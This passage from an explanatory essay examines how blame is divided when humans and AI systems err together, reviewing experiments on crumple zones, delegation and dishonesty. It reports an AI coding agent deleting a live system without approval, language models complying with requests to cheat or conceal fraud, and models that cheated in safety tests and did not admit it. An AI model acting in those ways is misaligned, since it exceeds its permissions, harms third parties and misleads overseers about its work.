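Suppose that, in the case of the bank's 100 wrongful refusals, the officer had time to read the 30 files with visible errors but never opened them, and the head of lending never ordered the comparison that would have exposed the other 70. Then $p$ is 0.3 for the officer and 0.7 for the head of lending. If the auditors put 80% of the blame on the officer, her share is 50 percentage points too high, but she was still negligent. If she had read the files and corrected every visible error, her $p$ would be zero, and blaming her for the other 70 would make her a scapegoat.

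People can misuse the concept by concluding that an operator isn't to blame because the system was badly designed. Bad design excuses an operator only to the extent that it took away her chance to prevent the harm. One useful test is whether most competent people with the same training, screen and workload would have made the same mistake. If so, replacing the operator would have changed little, and the blame belongs mainly to whoever set those conditions. At Three Mile Island, the misleading tank reading makes it plausible that most operators would have made the same mistake. This is less plausible for someone monitoring a system while watching television, as police suspected the safety driver was doing in Uber's fatal 2018 crash.

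The formula is only a rough guide. Someone has to judge each $p_i$, which for a single crash is at best a probability. The values can also add up to more than one, because either of two people might have prevented the same death. Kiener would say that both then owe a full answer, so the formula can show that blame was divided in the wrong proportions, but not that anyone owes only 30% of an answer. It also doesn't distinguish a moment's lapse from recklessness, which deserves more blame even if the harm is the same.

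Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients, a *New York Times* headline attributed it to a computer mistake. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could detect the malfunction only through patients' complaints of pain. She concludes that crumple zones are most likely just after a sudden, well-publicised accident. It also seems to matter whether the operator did something visible and the machine worked as designed. She uses only a few cases, chosen to illustrate the idea, so she can't show how common the pattern is. Controlled experiments can better measure how observers divide blame.

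### A culprit in place of a gap

A moral crumple zone puts too much blame on one person. When there is a gap in culpability, no one is culpable (every $p_i$ is zero), so any blame is too much.

An institution can use a crumple zone to hide a responsibility gap. Suppose the head of lending did order a competent comparison, and nobody could have anticipated the bias behind the seventy refusals. The bank would then have to tell the applicants that it had used a system whose failures no one could foresee, and that no one was to blame. If it had required the officer to click "approve" on each refusal, it could instead tell them that an employee had made a mistake, and keep using the system. An inquiry that stops at the last human signature will produce the same result, even if no one intends to deceive the applicants. The signature can just as easily hide a manager's negligence, so once investigators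 have found the operator's error, they have to keep asking what everyone else could have done.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that compulsory human review often gives an organisation both a legal defence and someone to blame when the system fails. They say that for review to be real, the operator needs to know why the system proposes an action and whether it can be reversed, have enough time to judge it, and be able to refuse it through the software.

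Medsker and Virmani give the example of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which Amazon assigned in December 2025 to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' cloud costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking for approval, causing a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon called it user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve changes had never covered AI agents. No one could have interrupted the deletion in time, but someone could have narrowed the permissions beforehand, so Medsker and Virmani go too far when they say no human could have prevented the failure. Whether the engineer deserves part of the blame depends on who set the permissions and who knew what Kiro might do with them. In either case, Amazon could have extended its approval rule to AI agents.

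### Work nobody credits

Medsker and Virmani also think Elish's account leaves out that the people who absorb the blame after a failure routinely prevent other failures, for which the system gets the credit. These workers include data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts, whose objections become training data but don't count as professional judgments. If the loan officer corrects 27 of the 30 visible errors, the bank may record that the model is reliable and that the officer missed three errors.

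This argument includes no new measurements, but it matters for the test because every correction is evidence of how the system fails. A deployer that keeps no record of corrections loses knowledge it should have had. The Paris court faulted Air France for a similar failure, the poor handling of crews' reports about iced probes. A log of the officer's 27 corrections would give her due credit and make it harder for her managers to say later that they had no warning.

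Workers may also have to answer for an AI system that hasn't malfunctioned. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors kept the final say, but that doesn't settle whether they are also liable for the software's errors. In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and staff explained the results to customers. Lee and colleagues call these workers "explainers-of-record". One banker said customers asked her why they had been turned down because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer", although she hadn't made the decision. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused. He could only tell the refused one that he didn't know why and was sorry.

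Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where a worker stays answerable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI. Two branch managers described bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters, where they believed from experience that the system had missed something important but had few ways to record an exception or change the result. If blame is judged against control, their share of any blame for a refusal in such a case should be close to none.

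However, the interviews don't establish that customers blamed these workers, because the researchers didn't interview any customers. Having to explain a decision is also less serious than being blamed for it. And because each way of using AI came almost entirely from one industry, the study can't show whether the problem comes from how authority was divided or from something about banking. Its evidence is strongest on what the workers experienced.

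In the management interviews, a recruiting director was free to reject the AI's recommendation, but said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Anyone in that workplace who overrides the AI must justify the choice to the team, whereas following a bad recommendation requires little explanation. An inquiry that measured the director's control only by his formal powers would overestimate how freely he could use them.

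## Whom do observers blame when a human and an AI err together?

Experimenters test whether observers generally blame the human by telling many people the same story but varying one detail, such as whether the human's partner is a machine. The answers measure how much responsibility people assign, not how much is warranted.

### A lending team with one human in it

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind, with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either "an Artificial Intelligence system" or a second employee. An audit then held the team responsible for a mistake, but nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, and a score of 100 meant the human was entirely responsible.

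In all four experiments, the human's share of the blame was larger with an AI partner than with a human one. This was despite good reasons to expect the AI to get most of the blame, since people often lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err and tend to shift blame away from themselves.

In the first experiment, 302 people imagined that they belonged to a team accused of discriminatory lending. On average they gave themselves 48 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague, so they still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. The difference between the two averages was the smallest of the differences and statistically the weakest (p = 0.036). In the third experiment, 296 people imagined having approved loans that clients couldn't repay, and they gave themselves 59 points with an AI and 48 with a colleague.

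The second experiment asked 602 outsiders to judge "Employee 1". In one version, the team had falsified clients' financial information, which led to loans the clients couldn't afford. In the other, it had put the wrong file numbers on applications, which only made extra work for another team. Employee 1 got about 65 points in both versions when working with an AI, compared with 51 and 54 when working with Employee 2. The seriousness of the harm made no detectable difference. In the fourth experiment, which compared outsiders with people who imagined being on the team, the gap was 9 to 10 points for both groups.

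Participants disagreed more than these averages show. When both team members were human, most participants divided responsibility almost evenly. With an AI on the team, answers in the falsification story were about twice as spread out (a standard deviation of 23 points rather than 11), so a sizeable minority probably held the AI more responsible than the human.

### Why the human's share rises

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because the AI seems less autonomous. In their view, people assume that an AI works within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. Participants in the second experiment rated which team member had more freedom to plan the work and decide without consulting anyone. The human scored 70 to 72 out of 100 when paired with an AI and about 53 when paired with another employee.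 Statistically, this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the human's responsibility rose.

The third and fourth experiments tested two other explanations. One was that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, so they compensate by taking responsibility for mistakes. But participants with an AI partner didn't feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The other explanation was that people see less of a mind in an AI. Participants rated the AI lower on abilities such as telling right from wrong and making plans, but these ratings didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

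The evidence for autonomy is weaker than it looks because participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, on the same kind of slider between the same two team members. Someone who had moved the first slider towards the human may have moved the next one the same way for consistency. The questions about mind used a separate seven-point scale and concerned only the partner, so they did not prompt participants in this way. A better test would vary how much authority the AI has in the story. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or the human had to follow a fixed procedure. If they are right, the human's share of responsibility should fall as companies let AI agents do more without human approval.

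The experiments have other limits. All the scenarios were imaginary, and someone who imagines being a loan officer may judge herself differently from someone who has turned applicants down. The scenarios also came from one industry, and the participants were English speakers from an online panel. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they didn't commit publicly to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

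Another problem is that the slider leaves out the bank, the vendor and the compliance department, although the bank chose the system and set up the team. It also fixes the total amount of responsibility, so every point taken from the AI goes to the human. A higher score for the human could mean that observers blamed her more, or only that they blamed the AI less.

### Blaming the human more, or the machine less

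Older experiments can separate these two possibilities because participants rated each party on its own scale. Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who had to watch and correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away, so both made a mistake.

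When participants knew that only one driver had made a mistake, they blamed that driver, whether human or machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, reports the average ratings from the first study, which combine blame with causal responsibility. A machine that wrongly swerved got 84 points out of 100, and the human it overrode got 19. A human who wrongly overrode a machine got 87, and the machine got 16.

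When both drivers made a mistake, the machine got off more lightly:

| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Rating of primary | Rating of secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The human's rating hardly depended on the partner. A human who failed to correct a mistake got 73 points if a machine had made it and 74 if another human had. The machine's rating, however, fell by 11 to 15 points when it shared the car with a human. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's skill don't seem to explain the drop.

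These figures suggest another way to read the lending experiments. If $b_H$ is the human's rating and $b_M$ is the partner's, the human's share of the blame is

$$s=\frac{b_H}{b_H+b_M}$$

When both drivers are human, each gets 50% of the blame. The human's share is about 56% when monitoring a machine and 59% when a machine is the monitor. This rise of 6 to 9 points overlaps with the 7 to 14 points in the lending experiments, yet the blame rating for the human never rose by more than about four. Nyilasy and colleagues may therefore have found that people excuse an AI more readily than a colleague, which would leave the employee no worse off in absolute terms, but their data can't confirm this. The distinction matters because an employer who punishes each person according to absolute blame would then treat the loan officer the same whether the colleague was a human or an AI, whereas a court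 that divides a fixed sum of damages might not.

### What a monitor does to the machine's blame

Awad and Levine's second study included both a fully automated car and one that a human was supposed to monitor. When the fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants gave the car or its manufacturer 76 points of blame and the passenger 33. When a human monitor also failed to act, the car or manufacturer got 60 points and the human 70. The machine made the same mistake in both cases, but its blame fell by 16 points and the human's more than doubled.

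Most of the increase in the human's blame seems warranted, because the monitor could have swerved and saved the pedestrian. The decrease in the machine's blame is harder to justify, because a second person's failure doesn't make the first failure any less serious, and by Kiener's rule another party's contribution is no excuse.

As Awad and colleagues point out, a human who monitors a machine has the job of correcting every error it makes. Any harm the machine causes will then look like a failure by both, even if the monitor had no realistic chance to prevent it. The manufacturer gains some protection just by giving someone the job. However, the experiments didn't vary how much time or information the monitor had, so they don't show that observers would blame a helpless monitor. Varying those conditions would directly test for a moral crumple zone.

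Studies have consistently found that people blame the human more than the machine when both err, but the gap has shrunk. In five studies, it was 16.9, 17.5, 3.6, 10.7 and 2.6 points. The third figure comes from dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one person or five, where it is less clear what counts as a mistake. The last two studies were Awad and Levine's replications, which presented the stories as newspaper articles. The final one used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, so its 2.6 points are the best estimate for the public as a whole. That difference is statistically reliable, but people blamed the driver and the car almost equally.

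With a gap this small, a different story or sample could easily reverse the result. A study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University found the reverse, with participants more likely to blame the automated system and its manufacturer than the human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. Awad and Levine worry that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when driver and car both err, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. Their national result gives this worry little support. The 16-point drop when a monitor is present supports it better, but it comes from an online sample in 2017, when few people had ever used a car that could steer itself.

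### Bad advice as an excuse

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether people who follow an AI's advice to be selfish can share the blame with it when punishment costs real money. They first had people choose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some of these people had read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

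A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the person who had made the choice. Evaluators knew what the advice had recommended and who or what had written it, but they didn't read the text. At the end, the experimenters randomly selected a tenth of the evaluators, carried out one decision from each, and paid everyone involved based on the results.

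Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing people who had chosen selfishly without any advice. They spent about a fifth less on those who had followed selfish advice, and the amount was about the same whether the advice came from the AI (4.33) or a human (4.35). They spent the most, about 6 points, on people who had chosen selfishly after either source advised them to be generous.

The lack of a difference between AI and human advice is informative because the study was large and preregistered. Its results are hard to reconcile with a gap between the two of more than about a third of a point for people who followed selfish advice. Leib and colleagues had expected human advice to be the better excuse, reasoning that people see a human adviser as more of a moral agent.

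On a 100-point slider, evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to people who followed selfish advice from an AI (64 points) than from a human (62), as expected. This comparison was exploratory, and the difference may have been too small to affect what evaluators were willing to pay. Evaluators also could not punish the adviser, which may have led them to think less about where the advice came from.

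### Letting a machine fail instead

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) studied delegation by having 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles, then choose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was another participant in one condition and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm made errors at the same rate as the people in the room, so neither kind of agent was more likely to be right.

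The people affected could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away. They set an amount in advance for each combination of choice and outcome. On average they added money even after a failure, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. In the algorithm condition, a decision-maker whose own wrong answer had cost them money got €0.85, while one who had delegated to the failed algorithm got €1.30. In the human condition, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

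Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may make it easier to escape punishment than human delegates do, but their evidence is thin. The difference of 44 cents in the algorithm condition is only just significant (p = 0.041), and it is one of four such comparisons. They report no direct test of whether the algorithm and human conditions differ, and a significant result in one but not the other doesn't establish that they do. When the outcome was good, people who delegated to the algorithm also got 32 cents more than those who relied on themselves. That difference wasn't significant, but it hints that participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm, regardless of the outcome.

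The decision-makers didn't take much advantage of any leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another person, which is not a significant difference. The best predictor of delegation was how many mistakes people thought they had made themselves.

### Why the results differ

The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. Leib and colleagues found that a person can receive less blame when a machine is involved than when she acts alone. She can still receive more blame than the machine, as Awad and Levine found. Neither result shows whether she would have been blamed less with a human partner. The lending experiments test this directly, but they measure only each party's share of the blame.

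The human's role also differs. The lending team decides jointly, so observers can imagine that the employee made the mistake or should have caught it. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, the person certainly made the selfish choice, and the adviser could only have influenced it. A person who delegates a puzzle doesn't produce the wrong answer. Monitoring may also be a special case, because Feier and colleagues cite research in which people placed less blame on humans who monitored an AI than on humans who worked without one.

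Blame probably depends most on what observers know about the cause. When they know that only the machine erred, they blame it about as much as they would a human. When an audit names only the team, they have to guess, and they seem to assume that the human had more say. If the bank records the model's score, the information the officer saw and what she did with it, an auditor can judge what each of them contributed. Without such records, she is likely to get a larger share of the blame than she would if she had worked with a human colleague, whatever she did.

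Finally, the experiments differ in whether money is at stake and who can be blamed. Some participants only moved a slider, while Leib's evaluators and Feier's participants dealt in real money. No one can fine a car, but people who blame a machine may partly mean the company behind it. In Awad and Levine's second study, some participants rated the car and others its manufacturer, and the ratings were similar. Observers who let the AI off in the lending and advice experiments had no company to blame in its place, because the lending story names no developer and GPT-4's maker had no stake in the advice game.

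| Study | Design | Who got more blame | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Four stories about a lending team, cause unknown, one slider to divide responsibility | A human with an AI partner, compared with a human with a human partner | About 7 to 14 points out of 100 |
| Awad and Levine, both err | Five studies of imaginary crashes, separate ratings | The human, compared with the machine | 2.6 to 17.5 points out of 100; 2.6 in the national sample |
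| Awad and Levine, one errs | Three studies of imaginary crashes, separate ratings | Whichever driver erred | 64 and 58 points out of 100; 12 in the dilemmas |
| Leib and colleagues, advice or none | Costly punishment of real selfish choices | People who had no advice, compared with those who followed selfish advice | 1.1 points out of 20 |
| Leib and colleagues, AI or human advice | The same, plus a responsibility slider | Punishment: neither. Rating: people who followed the AI | Punishment: 0.02 points out of 20. Rating: 2 points out of 100 |
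| Feier and colleagues, algorithm | Real rewards and deductions after a bad outcome | People who relied on themselves, compared with those who delegated | €0.44, within a range of €4 either way |
| Feier and colleagues, human agent | The same | No clear difference | €0.10, not significant |

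## Do people feel less responsible and behave worse when a machine shares the act?

However observers divide the blame, people who act through a machine also judge themselves, often before anything has gone wrong. Most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or cruel, and this discomfort keeps some of them from lying or doing harm when they would gain from it. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people escape this discomfort. They may play down the harm, decide that the victim deserved it, or treat the act as not theirs because a superior ordered it or many others took part.

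Distance from the victim makes harming them easier. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people ordered to give a stranger apparent electric shocks obeyed less when the stranger was physically closer, according to *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*. The same article cites estimates that 4% of drone operators had a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 12 to 17% of Iraq and Afghanistan veterans who had been in close combat. But the veterans had also been in danger themselves, so the difference is weak evidence about how responsible either group felt.

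A machine can also let people stay vague about what they want. A head of lending who wanted her staff to turn away a protected group would have to tell them or at least hint at it, but she can tell a model to minimise defaults and never ask how it does so. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rent-setting algorithm whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and which allegedly fixed prices illegally, though probably nobody had told it to. Köbis and colleagues suspected that such instructions make cheating easier because the person giving them never has to state the dishonest part.

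### Cheating without saying so

Köbis and colleagues tested this idea in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people watched ten rolls of a die and reported each number, earning one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which earned 35 cents if reported honestly. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

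| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12 to 16% |

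The figures come from two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, which gave very similar results. In the second experiment, participants could choose whether to use the program, and the shares for the three programs include only those who did.

The dial makes people look somewhat worse than they were. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have had a 14% chance of being honest, almost exactly the observed rate. Someone who chose the second setting out of indecision counted as a partial cheat. Still, random choice can't explain the whole result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as possible by turning the dial all the way to profit. The pattern also held when Köbis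 and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Honesty fell by 20 percentage points among people who wrote rules for the program, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Vagueness doesn't explain the drop, because to cheat, these people had to write down that the program should report, say, a two as a six. Some people may cheat just because something else does the reporting.

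About half of the participants chose to use the program whichever of the three interfaces it had, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the interface let them be vague. The vague interfaces therefore seem to have tempted people who were already using them, rather than attracting people looking for an excuse.

Such interfaces also do little to reduce the responsibility people deserve. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answer was correct. A participant who picked the set containing only sixes could foresee the result and chose it freely, so she deserves about as much blame as if she had typed the sixes herself.

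These two experiments compare using a machine with acting alone, so they can't show whether a human helper would have had the same effect. To find out, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines.

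A later study repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and 35% of whatever income they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. That difference is statistically reliable but small. In a further study, participants chose a helper by looking at its past reports. They preferred dishonest helpers of both kinds, but were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Most of the extra cheating therefore seems to come from handing over the task and being able to stay vague about it, and only a little from the helper being a machine.

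### A helper that rarely refuses

The helpers differed much more. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to other participants and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The human helpers lost a bonus if they didn't do what the writer wanted. Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions over 96% of the time, according to the institute. When the instructions asked for full cheating in the die-roll task, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%.

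If the same people sent the same fully dishonest requests to GPT-4 instead of to one another, it would carry out more than twice as many (93/42 ≈ 2.2 and 61/26 ≈ 2.3). This increase could happen without anyone feeling less responsible. A human assistant's conscience is a check on whoever gives the orders, and an employer who replaces her with a compliant model loses that check.

Köbis and colleagues also ran the requests through three other models. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. They then tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds a deployer's standing instructions to the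 model, or at the end of the user's message.

The flat prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only one of the six combinations that made all four models mostly refuse. GPT-4, the oldest of them, mostly refused under every combination, so the newer models were harder to correct. In the tax game, warnings in the user's message generally worked better than they had with dice, though less so for Llama. But a user who wants to cheat won't add a prohibition to their own request, so the deployer would have to attach one automatically and anticipate each kind of cheating.

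Newer models vary widely in what they will do for an employer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) gave 16 models the job of protecting a company's profits, which meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. The four that resisted were Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had misreported dice on request almost every time, so whether a model will tell a small lie is a poor guide to whether it will help conceal a serious crime.

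Some newer models also break rules without being asked to. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their own attempts to cheat in its tests. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A user might give such a model an honest instruction and pass on a dishonest result. She would reasonably feel little responsibility, because she didn't know the result was dishonest.

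Many people would rather not delegate such decisions. After trying the task alone, with a person and with a machine, 74% of participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues said they would prefer to do it themselves in future, including a majority of those who had cheated. A deployer could therefore prevent some dishonesty by making it easy not to delegate.

### Overseers with one option left

Köbis and colleagues studied people who tell a machine what to do. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how responsible human monitors feel when software narrows their options.

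The 274 participants watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and handed over control. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out the least suitable ones, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the system never greyed out the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash.

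Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. These ratings did not detectably differ among participants with two, four or six actions. Participants with one action also chose more accurately and faster, but those with two did no better than those with six. Every group rated the developer's responsibility about the same, so participants with one action did not shift their responsibility to the developer.

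The lower ratings seem reasonable. A person with one button could reject the action it offered, but that would not have saved the drone, and participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. The higher ratings are more questionable. Nobody in any group could have prevented the tenth crash. If participants were mainly thinking of that crash, those with several buttons felt more responsible even though they had no more control over it. The extra buttons gave them a reason to think they could have chosen better.

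A designer could exploit this by leaving a second button on the screen, which may be enough to make an operator feel answerable even if it makes her no better at preventing harm. Such pseudo-choices, which Faas and colleagues warn against, would be particularly useful to an organisation that wanted an operator to accept the blame for its system's failures.

The experiment doesn't show that feeling less responsible makes people behave worse. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible, and they performed better because the software had removed all the wrong answers. They were also novices watching a simulation, and a professional with a duty to the public might feel responsible even with only one available action.

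### Sharing a selfish choice

For *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) ran an experiment at the University of Jena in which a participant could choose an equal split, which gave everyone €10, or a selfish one, which gave the participant €12 and left a powerless recipient with €2. Some participants decided alone. Others decided with a partner who received the same amount as they did, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. The partner was either another participant or a computer that chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier sessions. Participants knew this, so the computer was no less predictable than a person. When the partner was a computer, a third participant with no say received the partner's money, which kept the stakes the same.

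Participants then rated their responsibility on a 100-point scale before learning the outcome. Those who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible than those with a human partner. Ratings with a computer partner were about 2 points lower than with a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sharing the choice with a computer lowered felt responsibility by about 16 points compared with deciding alone. When Kirchkamp and Strobel summarise their result as no effect on perceived responsibility, they mean that a computer partner had the same effect as a human partner.

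In Nyilasy and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants who imagined being loan officers took a larger share of the responsibility when their partner was an AI, but the slider they used measured only how they divided responsibility with that partner. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants rated their own responsibility on a separate scale after making a choice with real money at stake, so their answers are better evidence of how responsible people feel.

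The lower ratings made little difference to what participants did. People who decided alone chose selfishly least often, those who decided with a computer did so more often, and those who decided with another person did so most often, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Guilt also differed little between the groups. With only about 61 decision-makers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In an earlier, smaller experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, 65% of people chose selfishly when the selfish outcome needed a partner's agreement, compared with 26% of those who decided alone.

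Fernández Domingos and colleagues found in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) that handing a decision to a machine can even make people more cooperative. In a collective risk dilemma, each member of a group contributes to a common fund, and everyone risks losing their remaining money if the fund falls short of a target. An agent that contributes generously can therefore serve its owner's interests as well as the group's. In the die-roll and tax experiments, participants had nothing to gain from an honest agent except a clear conscience.

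### Advisers and managers

A machine can also change what people do by giving them reasons, whether or not they feel less responsible. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had a robot advise military cadets on moral decisions, and its recommendations changed some of their choices. When the robot then recommended putting the protection of civilians first, most of the cadets who had changed their choices did so again, often returning to their original choice. They justified their decisions by citing outcomes, duties of protection, their own values and trust in their teammate. Trusting a teammate can be a way of passing on responsibility or an honest judgment that the adviser knows better. Since the advice moved the cadets in both directions, whether it improved or worsened their conduct would depend on what the robot recommended.

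Supervising AI may affect how managers behave even when they share no decision with it. He, Ni and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations*, studied leaders who supervise both people and AI, such as a compliance manager who gives routine contract clauses to software and difficult cases to human experts. He and colleagues argue that such managers have to judge their staff by standards like fairness and empathy, and the machines by standards like efficiency and accuracy. Switching between the two may lead managers to think that moral rules depend on the context, a view known as moral relativism, and then to behave less ethically.

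The Journal of Management Studies' *Beyond Efficiency*, the researchers' own summary, reports that four studies in the United States and China supported this account. They included experiments and a field survey conducted in several waves. The effect was weaker among leaders who like clear, definite answers. The summary does not give the size of the effect, so it is hard to tell how worried an employer should be.

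If He and colleagues are right, a manager could feel fully responsible for her decisions and still make worse ones, because she has come to think the rules are flexible. They recommend that organisations state clearly who is responsible for outcomes that involve AI. This is sensible, but it doesn't address the cause they propose, a change in what managers think is right.

### Does the feeling cause the conduct?

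Suppose the bank found that officers who work with its model feel less responsible and also treat applicants worse. The feeling might have caused the conduct, or the model might have caused each separately, for instance by making officers feel like spectators and making careless refusals quicker. The conduct might also have come first, with officers who had treated people badly telling themselves afterwards that the model was to blame.

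Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, came closest to separating these possibilities. Participants made 30 choices between a selfish and a more generous way to divide money with another person. An algorithm trained on these choices then made a 31st by itself, which determined half of the pair's total pay. Depending on the group, the training data came from the participant alone, the participant and one other person, or the participant and 99 others.

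People who shared the training with one or 99 others chose more selfishly than those who trained the algorithm alone. The difference seems to have depended on whether they alone determined how the algorithm would treat somebody, rather than on money. People whose choices barely affect the algorithm have less to gain from training it, so they may take more for themselves now. To test this explanation, Klockmann and colleagues added a group who trained an algorithm alone but whose algorithm decided the pay of two strangers. These participants had nothing to gain from the training, yet they were no more selfish than people who trained an algorithm for themselves.

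This is good evidence that diluting people's influence makes them more selfish. Klockmann and colleagues attribute the effect to a weaker feeling of responsibility, which is plausible, but they varied influence. Participants might have felt just as responsible as before and decided that generosity was pointless if 99 other people's choices would outweigh theirs. This explanation fits the group of 100 better than the pairs, though, because someone who supplies half of the training data still has a lot of influence.

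The connection between feeling less responsible and behaving worse is weaker in studies that measured both. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but could not clearly interpret the answers, even though honesty had fallen from 95% to below 20%. In Jena, people clearly felt less responsible when they shared the decision, but they did not clearly act more selfishly.

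In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) found a connection between responsibility and behavior. They gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35% did, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it. Generous people were also more likely to involve it, presumably because they feel most uncomfortable keeping the money and have the most use for an excuse.

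However, participants chose whether to involve the AI, so those who did may have already planned to give less. They may also have come to see ChatGPT as responsible because they wanted to keep the money. Tontrup and Sprigman's results fit the idea that people use AI to feel less responsible and then behave worse, but they also fit the reverse order, in which people decide to behave worse first.

The evidence that some ways of using a machine lead to worse conduct is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people behave worse because they feel less responsible. This matters to an employer choosing a remedy. If feeling less responsible is the cause, the bank could improve its officers' conduct by reminding them that they are responsible, perhaps by having them sign each decision. If it isn't, signing might only make them feel worse about what they would have done anyway. Changing the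 instructions people can give the machine is a safer remedy, because participants who had to spell out the rules cheated far less than those who only set a goal, whatever they felt about it.

<!-- Editor: the Salatino and colleagues (2025) cadet study is left out. The researcher's note says to drop it if the tool's bar covers the study itself, and nothing supplied settles whether it does. -->

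## Why do human monitors miss what the machine gets wrong?

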